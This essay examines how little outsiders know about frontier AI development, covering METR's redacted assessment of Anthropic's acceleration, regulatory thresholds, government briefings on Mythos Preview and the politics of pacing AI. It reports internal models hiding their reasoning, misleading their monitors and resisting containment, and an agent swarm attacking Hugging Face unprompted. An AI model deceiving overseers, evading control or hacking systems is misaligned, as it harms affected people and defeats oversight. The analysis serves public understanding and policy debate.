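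Beyond that, the evidence is thin. Amodei's forecast about code was too early for his own company and much too early for the industry. On the one scored question where known insiders took part, their group did no better than economists. Nobody has shown that company staff are better or worse than outsiders at predicting employment, economic growth or the arrival of AGI.

Even a good record of forecasting next year's benchmarks wouldn't show whose longer-term forecasts to believe. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views about the risks humanity faces this century, with accurate and inaccurate forecasters divided over those risks in much the same way.

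If company staff really are closer to the truth than outsiders on 60 percent of questions, a study would need about 200 independent questions to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing this from luck at the usual 5 percent significance level. If they are closer on 75 percent, about 30 questions would be enough. Amodei and Altman have made far too few public predictions for such a comparison, and most of them concern their own companies.

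Anthropic's survey includes forecasts for 2027, which will be the first large set from known insiders and outsiders that anyone can compare with what happens. The survey's eight tasks are closely related, so a single surprise in AI progress could make one group look right about all of them. Anthropic would also need to let someone else judge which of the tasks AI can do by then.

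## What happened when outside evaluators were let into a company's records?

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR study its internal records to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR calls this a high-access assessment, in which outside evaluators see a company's non-public data and interview its staff. On 5 November, METR published its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. Readers could not check much of this because of Anthropic's redactions.

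### The terms of the study

METR assigned a small team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied figures on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to a list quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR also saw measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

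*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR neither asked for nor received access to test the unreleased models itself, so it relied on scores that Anthropic had measured. Anthropic could also refuse any request. Midway through, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR hadn't reached a conclusion, so the cancellation didn't suppress a finding, but METR couldn't require Anthropic to answer.

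METR alone chose its methods and conclusions. Anthropic had a contractual right to redact non-public information from the published report, but METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

METR took no payment, as usual. It used its free access to Anthropic's models mostly to analyse data. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

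### How METR arrived at "twice as fast"

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI's original uses item response theory, a statistical method that exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. In a simple form, the method assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

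where c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer looks for the values that best fit all the known results at once. It can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. If a is 1 and the model is 4 points above the difficulty, it should score about 98 percent, and one more point of capability would raise the score by only about 1 percentage point. Easy benchmarks therefore reveal little about strong models. METR warned that this is increasingly true of Anthropic's benchmarks.

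According to the online reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect the public and internal data, so nobody can directly compare Anthropic's scores with Epoch AI's published scores.

METR compared how fast the scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. For models that Anthropic never released, METR could use the date when most employees first had access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that in August Anthropic disclosed one such model, Model 2, which it had no plans to release.

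| Analysis | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement of Anthropic | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The main estimate implies that Anthropic made almost two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. But its confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, which stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. These produced the range from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of them fitted the data about equally well.

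METR had two possible explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, so a return to ordinary progress could look like acceleration.

Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared and no lasting change of pace after it. Including the newer, unreleased internal models made a lasting change look more likely and raised the estimate to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model.

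That increase is small compared with the uncertainty, but whether it is a one-time jump or a new trend matters a great deal to a forecaster. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year. After a one-time jump, a forecaster should expect another 20 points over the next two years. If the index now rises 1.9 times as fast, they should expect 38.

Most of METR's team concluded from the index and evidence they couldn't publish that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result someone can grade. How much models have improved at more open-ended work is less certain. The summary of an Associated Press story in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) didn't mention the range or that the conclusion covered only well-specified tasks.

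### How much of the acceleration came from AI

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain the acceleration. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. By October 2026, it tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

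Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR found that AI was mostly helping people with their research and could not yet make very important contributions on its own to the central parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life" there.

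An 80 percent share of the acceleration doesn't mean that AI doubled the pace by itself. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase, and Anthropic would have reached 1.2 without it. AI then made progress faster by a factor of

2 / 1.2 = 1.67

Assuming that AI's share is still 80 percent, the same calculation gives about 1.2 if the overall pace is 1.3 times the old pace, and about 2.1 if it is three times the old pace.

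In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's employees gave a much higher number, saying on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. One reason for caution is METR's trial in early 2025, in which programmers believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

But the polls could be accurate and still be consistent with METR's estimate. Suppose AI makes 55 percent of the work on a project 12 times faster, and doesn't affect the other 45 percent, such as waiting for a training run to finish. The project would take

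0.45 + 0.55/12 = 0.50

of the original time, so it would finish only twice as fast. Making the first part infinitely fast would raise this to just 2.2 times. Researchers can also run ten quick experiments and learn nothing useful from any of them.

Before the assessment, outsiders had to infer all this from a few published figures. Redwood Research complained in the spring that Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it conducted the staff survey behind its earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain. At METR, Thomas Kwa argued from Anthropic's public figures on code that AI had plausibly more than doubled researchers' output, but some colleagues rejected his argument.

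### What Anthropic told the public in August

METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which covered the period up to 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the public version described AI as speeding up research significantly, but not yet doubling its speed.

In the private version, Anthropic was less sure. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

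The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't false. But a reader couldn't tell from it whether the company meant 1.3 or 1.97, or that it considered a figure above two plausible. Disclosing that uncertainty would probably not have helped a competitor train a better model.

The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't speaking for the team, concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had crossed it. Anthropic said in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected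 from future models.

Anthropic's factor of two in August and METR's in November measure different things. Anthropic compared what its research achieved with what it would have achieved without AI, while METR compared Anthropic's pace with the company's earlier pace. The rough calculation from METR's central guesses puts AI's contribution at 1.67 in October, which is lower than Anthropic's private estimate for July. AI's contribution is unlikely to have fallen over the summer, so the estimates probably differ because nobody can yet measure it precisely.

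### METR's review of the earlier report

METR had already found problems with how Anthropic presented its evidence. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the published evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had seen nothing else. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

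The main problem was a survey of how employees used the model. METR criticised its small sample, its wording and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument focused on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before that point. Within six months, METR's main assessment was about that kind of acceleration.

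The February report depended heavily on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic hadn't published. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* could correct a miscounted survey answer, but it states that METR didn't examine whether it was appropriate to leave out the tests and monitoring.

### What Anthropic removed, and why

In the November assessment, METR included a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had removed key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that readers therefore had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

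The missing details about bottlenecks are a serious loss for forecasters. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't see which obstacles it considered or how close any of them might be. If a company were about to run short of chips for experiments, for example, the pace of progress could level off even while AI systems kept getting better at programming.

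Anthropic says the redacted details could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect and the person responsible for its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Anthropic had already argued in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it couldn't publish commercially sensitive information about computing power and training, or details that malicious actors could use. It proposed to show this material to evaluators instead and let them publish their reasoning.

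The argument is fairly strong for estimates of algorithmic progress, since a rival who learned where Anthropic had made its largest gains would know where to look for similar ones. METR recorded the company's reasons without endorsing them, and outsiders can't judge those reasons without seeing the material.

METR had accepted similar terms in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. That study examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might deliberately cause harm. METR tested internal models and gave each company a private report. It then needed the companies' approval to publish non-public evidence, but they had no editorial control over its conclusions.

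In the May report, METR said that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. But in November, Anthropic withheld most of the best evidence from readers. Both agreements let companies block publication of private evidence, so the subject of each report probably explains much of the difference. Forecasters most need to know how quickly a company is improving its models, and why, but those facts are also especially useful to competitors.

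METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic said in its October announcement that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. METR took no payment, but it can't carry out studies like this one without a company's permission. It criticised Anthropic openly, which made its work more credible, but an evaluator with a legal right of access would not have had to risk its future access to do so.

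### What METR's access changed

The assessment changed some informed outsiders' minds. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz thinks they should have been less surprised, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying publicly that AI was accelerating their work. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put its own speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

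Sceptics had good reason to discount a company's account of its own success. METR gave them a second opinion from people who had seen the records and didn't share the company's financial interest. That opinion was only partly independent, because METR used Anthropic's measurements and didn't run the models itself. A mistake in those measurements could have carried over into METR's estimate.

The study provides little evidence on whether Anthropic's staff are good forecasters. METR saw the company's predictions for a future model but didn't publish any. Once Anthropic has trained that model, METR could compare the predictions with the results and report only how large the errors were. This would give the public its first record of how accurate a company's private forecasts were, perhaps without revealing any training methods.

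On 15 October, two weeks before the study ended, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. This access should help with studies that would otherwise end after a few weeks, but it won't help readers much if Anthropic redacts the next report as heavily.

On 27 November the British House of Commons committee responsible for business and science also wrote to Anthropic, asking to see the evidence behind METR's report. Pip White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that withholding them made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing.

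The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), wrote back the same day. He recognised the case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that Anthropic could still show them to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

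## What does the gap do to public oversight?

The British committee knew what to ask Anthropic for because METR had told the public what was missing from its report. Regulators rarely have that much information. They write rules about the models they know, and by the time the rules apply, companies may be using newer models that the rules don't fit.

### Rules for last year's models

Rules on frontier AI often cover only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, but President Trump has since rescinded the order.

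A fixed threshold like this goes out of date as training methods improve. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations now, and the requirement falls by a factor of r a year, then after n years it takes

10^26 / r^n

After two years that is about 10^25 operations if r is 3, but only about 3 × 10^22 if r is 60. A legislature that spends two years on a bill would therefore have to guess at a threshold, and could be wrong by a factor of 400. A company's staff know their own rate of improvement much better than legislators do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments make thresholds easy to update and be ready to replace the metric altogether. Governor Newsom requested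 the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed California's bill on frontier AI.

Many safeguards also start only when a company releases a model. METR has argued that powerful AI, unlike a car, can be dangerous before its release, because somebody could steal the model, employees could misuse it, or it could pursue unintended goals while working on the company's own computers. METR wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to test it for dangerous abilities at least before most of their staff start using it.

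According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, 42 days before the company announced the model. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a voluntary framework, ordered by President Trump in June, that allows the government to vet a model for up to 30 days before its public release. Even if that framework had existed in the spring and the government had used all 30 days, Anthropic's staff would have had the model for 12 days before the vetting began.

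Testing earlier wouldn't be enough either. Early results worried Anthropic enough that it held a 24-hour safety review before letting most staff use Mythos Preview, and the model passed. But IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use by staff. A regulator would have needed information from inside the company throughout that period rather than a single test result at the start or end.

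### Thresholds that companies set and measure

Regulators who lack their own tests may have to rely on the companies' definitions of danger. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting those rules at the time because most dated from 2023. Two weeks later, OpenAI said that Astra had reached the critical level for cybersecurity and that it would soon release the model broadly, at first limiting the most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

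OpenAI may have had good reasons to rewrite the rules, because dangers that were hypothetical in 2023 had become practical. But a law that relied on OpenAI's definition would have let the company change its obligations just as they were about to apply.

A company's own tests can also stop capturing its models' progress. Anthropic said in August that it was less confident than before in its assessment of its internal Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Yet its staff were using the model "heavily", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A law that only made companies follow their own policies wouldn't have kept Mythos Preview off the market. Anthropic stated in a footnote that its safety policy hadn't required it to restrict the model.

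Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that disclosure works only when the overseer can understand what the company discloses. A statistician could check the software that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, if the vendor revealed how it worked. But frontier models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, so even an inspector with complete access might misjudge them. Rost compares only six cases, though, and the most capable models are also subject to the weakest rules, so it isn't clear whether the technology or the rules make these models hard to oversee.

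### Who knew about Mythos Preview, and when

Mythos Preview could find and exploit serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, so governments had an obvious interest in hearing about it early. The public record allows a fairly good reconstruction of what they learned in 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version |
| March | Some private partners start using the model |
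| About a week before the announcement | Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent discuss AI safety with the heads of technology companies |
| Before 7 April | Anthropic briefs senior US officials |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model |
| 17 April | Bessent and the White House chief of staff meet Anthropic's chief executive; the European Commission says it is talking to the company |
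| 7–8 May | Anthropic briefs federal agencies' chief information officers |
| Mid-May | Anthropic briefs members of the House Homeland Security Committee |
| About June | The main US civilian cyberdefence agency gets full access |

The claim about briefings before the launch comes from Anthropic. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports the company's statement that the briefings covered both attack and defence, and Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder, to the same effect. Two other accounts make the claim believable. heise's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* describes the call with Vance and Bessent. David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's technology council and isn't trying to flatter the company, recalled that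 Dario Amodei came to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". But in these statements Anthropic doesn't say how long before the launch the briefings took place, and it could have been six weeks or two days.

Hearing about a model is also much less useful than being able to test it. Anthropic briefed agencies on its Mythos model, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect American banks and power plants. But Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA still couldn't use the model two weeks after it was announced, while more than 40 companies and other organisations could. JPMorganChase, one of the banks CISA is supposed to help, was a launch partner in *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's programme for using the model defensively. Defense One (2026) reported in June that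 CISA had access, but that the White House still hadn't told the agency clearly how to use the model.

Lawmakers were further behind. The House committee was briefed in mid-May, about eleven weeks after Anthropic's staff started using the model, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). State officials had to rely on what the company published. For example, *Anthropic Claude Mythos*, a bulletin from California's emergency services office (Cal OES), uses the words "Anthropic claims" when warning public bodies about the model's abilities.

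Anthropic had a good reason not to tell everyone. When the model was announced, about 99 percent of the flaws it had found were still unfixed, and a leak could have helped criminals. The US government also slowed itself down. It had tried to label Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reports that the subject had become a "hot potato" for some officials. Earlier information would have helped CISA only if its superiors had been willing to deal with the company.

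### Governments without a frontier developer

The European Union had less information than Washington and no legal power to demand more. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*, a spokesman for the European Commission said on 17 April that the Commission had received "certain information". He added that Anthropic had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which requires companies to assess risks even from services they may not offer in Europe. Anthropic later declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cyber agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

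IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes the Commission's promise to obtain access to Mythos, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August. August was almost four months after the Mythos announcement, and by then Anthropic had launched Mythos 5 and was using Model 2 internally. The new powers may still help with later models, but they came too late for the first decisions about Mythos Preview.

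Britain did better because its AI Security Institute already had a working relationship with Anthropic. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that the institute was the only European body able to test Mythos directly. But that access isn't secure. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British testers until it had made sure American systems were safe. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives the reason as "Because they're American companies". Britain could lose early access because of a decision in Washington, even with the best-funded institute of its kind.

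### What senators learned from Axios

In November, lawmakers learned from journalists that people at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted their companies could control what they were building. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Some models had reportedly hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models internal, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

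Neither company denied the account in its published reply. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It also said it might slow down even if that hurt the company, and that it had already delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

Politicians responded within about a day. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) quotes four senators, all Democrats or allied with them. Mark Kelly called for safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies. Brian Schatz said it was indefensible to leave the matter until next year, Chris Van Hollen told Congress to act, and Bernie Sanders demanded a pause in advanced AI development.

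The senators had little evidence to work with. More than two dozen sources are a tiny share of the two companies' staff, and "many employees" could mean 5 percent or 50 percent. The article included no test results that readers could use to judge how hard the models were to control. An official examiner could have asked who held these views and which tests had prompted them.

Parts of the story had been public for months, though. In August, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a newsletter writer that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", and Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". A Senate committee could have called both companies in September to explain these statements. But it couldn't have learned from them how far employees' views differed from official policy.

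If companies keep their best models to themselves, rules that apply only once a model is publicly released will cover less and less of frontier AI.

### Fast progress behind closed doors

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research warned that progress inside an AI company could speed up enormously while the public saw little change. A company that wanted to move faster used to need more researchers, chips or money, and outsiders could see at least some of that. But if AI does the research, a company can use its best internal model to build a better one, then use that to build the next. Apollo worried that a misaligned model could influence its successors unnoticed, and that the company's leaders could gain great power before anyone knew to object.

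Evidence from 2026 supports the first part of the argument. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled and that AI accounted for most of the increase, which wasn't obvious from public models alone. At that pace, keeping a model secret for six months puts a company as far ahead as keeping it secret for a year would have before.

Less evidence supports the idea that such progress could stay hidden for long. OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on their own acceleration, employees talked to reporters, and both companies needed to impress investors. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make very important contributions to the central parts of training on its own. Apollo's scenario depends on models that can do so, and on a company willing and able to keep quiet about them.

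### The evidence dilemma

Whether a government should act early or wait for stronger evidence depends on a few quantities, as a simple model of the *International AI Safety Report*'s evidence dilemma shows. Suppose a danger is real with probability p and would do harm H if nobody prevented it, and that a rule which prevents it costs C. Acting now costs C, whether or not the danger is real. Waiting costs nothing if the danger isn't real. If it is, there is a probability q that the evidence arrives in time to adopt the rule. The average cost of waiting is then

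p × [qC + (1 − q)H]

Suppose, as an invented example, that p is 10 percent, H is 100 and C is 5. If the evidence always arrives in time, the expected loss from waiting is 0.5, compared with 5 from acting now. If it never does, the expected loss from waiting rises to 10, so acting now is better. With these numbers, the government should wait only if it has at least a 53 percent chance of getting the evidence in time.

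A government that can see test results from companies' internal models will get earlier warnings, so it can more safely wait before regulating. This gives companies that fear premature regulation a reason to share what they know. But a warning six months ahead comes too late for a legislature that needs three years to pass a law, so how safely a government can wait also depends on how quickly it can act.

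Better information won't settle every disagreement, because two people who see the same test results could still reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about p or H. In this example, waiting is always the better choice if p is only 1 percent, because the loss from waiting is then at most 1.

Acting early has drawbacks. When OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in late 2019, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. If a law of that year had required a licence for every model of GPT-2's size, it would now apply to models that run on a phone. CFG warns that the EU's AI Act may also prove premature and commit institutions to an approach that doesn't suit the way AI develops.

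### Can governments lose the ability to restrain AI?

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours halting the development of more advanced AI, thinks that governments that wait could lose the option of acting. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which governments could find and monitor in large data centres. The finished model can run on a few chips, and its parameters, about a terabyte, fit on an ordinary hard drive. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. Barnett argues that governments would therefore have to stop a dangerous model before a company trained it.

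Barnett lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder, and considers five of them almost impossible to reverse:

- continued improvement in training methods;
- new and much more efficient kinds of AI;
- the development of a catastrophically dangerous model;
- the release of such a model;
- the release of models that can survive and spread without human help.

Some obstacles to public oversight are reversible, such as the companies' political influence. But governments may get no clear sign that they have reached a point of no return, so Barnett recommends that they act early by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated and requiring companies to report what their models can do.

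The argument is convincing about copies, because a government can repeal a bad law but can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. It is less convincing about timing. If nobody can recognise the point of no return, the same reasoning would have supported acting in 2019 and will support it every year from now on. The argument needs an estimate of the downsides of early action, which Barnett calls relatively small without calculating them. That seems fair for reporting rules, but less obviously so for limits on who may buy chips.

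Barnett's definition of danger is also very broad. It includes models that can substantially help develop harmful successors, while the plan assumes existing models are safe enough to keep running. Anthropic's models were already speeding up its research in 2026, so anyone taking the definition literally might conclude that the window had partly closed.

Governments still have most of their ordinary power over companies at home, however. O'Brien reports that in June, Anthropic took two new models offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a US directive against their use by foreign nationals. This shows that the US government can quickly remove a product from sale, but not that it could stop a company from using a model internally or recover a stolen copy.

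### The comparison with tobacco and oil

In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues look for lessons in industries that knew about harms before the public did. Tobacco companies publicly denied for decades that smoking caused cancer, despite internal evidence that it did. Exxon publicly cast doubt on climate science, although its own scientists had made climate projections from the late 1970s onwards. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues checked those projections in 2023 and found that most had been accurate. The report concludes that governments should "trust but verify", drawing on an industry's expertise but checking its safety claims independently.

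Like tobacco and oil companies, AI companies have private evidence and commercial reasons to withhold it, but the comparison fails in two ways. Smoking was already killing people and carbon dioxide was already warming the planet, whereas the worst dangers of AI are predictions that may be wrong. Frontier developers also often warn about their own products, which tobacco companies didn't.

In other respects outsiders are worse off with AI than they were with tobacco or climate change. British researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950 by interviewing hospital patients, and university scientists could build their own climate models, but no university can study a model that exists only inside Anthropic. Evidence about AI also goes out of date much faster. A 1960 internal document about cigarettes was still useful to lawyers in the 1990s, but a test result from an AI company may describe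 a model that its staff stopped using months ago.

### Should oversight wait for harm?

Some critics think governments should respond to harms that have happened rather than to forecasts. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because forecasters have no similar past events to learn from and no good theory to use instead. The 2022 forecasting tournament gives their argument some support, since participants' accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to their views on the risks of the coming century.

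Responding to harm has often produced good laws. In 1937 a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Legislators knew what had gone wrong, and few people could call the law unnecessary. But Congress acted only after people had died, and it concluded that it should not wait for more deaths before acting.

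Learning from accidents works best when early harms are small and visible, but neither is guaranteed with AI. Unreleased models were responsible for the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so regulators also need reports about what happens inside companies. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a reporting system for accidents but don't think governments should rely on it alone. They point out that people can predict the enormous damage a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one explode.

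Many experts expect governments to end up waiting until something goes wrong. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that only 5 percent of the foreign policy experts they surveyed expected domestic institutions, such as regulators and courts, to keep up with AI. More than 70 percent thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. The survey asked about 2035, and expertise in foreign policy doesn't make someone a good forecaster of AI or of legislation. If the experts are right about the accident, legislators may respond with rules for the model that caused it when companies are already using its successors.

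## What does the gap do to democratic debate?

In the autumn of 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies publicly asked for limits on their own industry. They based much of their case on what they had seen inside their companies, so voters and legislators couldn't fully check it. Most Americans already wanted more AI regulation, but by early December Congress had passed no new law.

### Who chooses the questions

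In 1962, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed out that power includes the ability to decide what people argue about. AI companies have some of this power because they are often the first to learn that something has changed, and can announce it together with the policy they prefer.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. The comparison presents slow politics as the problem. A union or a worried parent might instead ask why companies are allowed to move faster than any legislature can follow.

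Campaigners had been asking that since at least 2023, when some called for a pause in AI development. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. By September 2026 he had concluded that the models were worth studying and that companies should slow down. The president and the Speaker of the House commented within two days. They didn't adopt his plan, but he had brought the question to their attention.

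### When a forecast changes what it predicts

A forecast that a bank will fail can lead customers to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail. Social scientists call this reflexivity, the tendency of a forecast to change the outcome it predicts.

Forecasts of rapid AI progress can work similarly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was talking of a $30 trillion potential market as it prepared to go public. If that is a yearly figure, it is about a quarter of world output, which is plausible only if AI will soon be able to do a large share of human work. Investors who believe this will pay for more chips, which help companies build better models sooner.

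For example, suppose a new capability needs 27 times as much computing power as a company has now. If the company's computing power triples every year, the capability will arrive in three years. But if the company forecasts two years, and investors believe it and pay for computing power to grow 5.2-fold each year instead, the forecast will come true, because 5.2 × 5.2 is about 27.

Now suppose the same forecast alarms the government, which makes the company wait 90 days before using each new model to develop the next. If four models come before the new capability and the company can do nothing useful during the waits, it loses almost a year. The capability then arrives after about three years, as it would have if nobody had forecast anything. The company knew the same things in both cases, but its forecast looks excellent in the first and a year too early in the second.

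Nobody has measured how strong this effect is for AI. Investors also respond to Anthropic's existing revenue, and political attention can speed up progress as well as slow it. When technology executives met President Trump in September, for example, he backed a rapid expansion of data centres.

### What the companies asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build better AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

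Outsiders could check some of this. METR had investigated the attack and published its findings, and in November it supported the claim about acceleration, though Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. Nobody outside could check the 6-to-12-month forecast, which Amodei presented as a worry rather than the result of a calculation. The forecast may also be impossible to score later, because if companies slow down and no such botnet appears, the warning could have worked or been wrong from the start.

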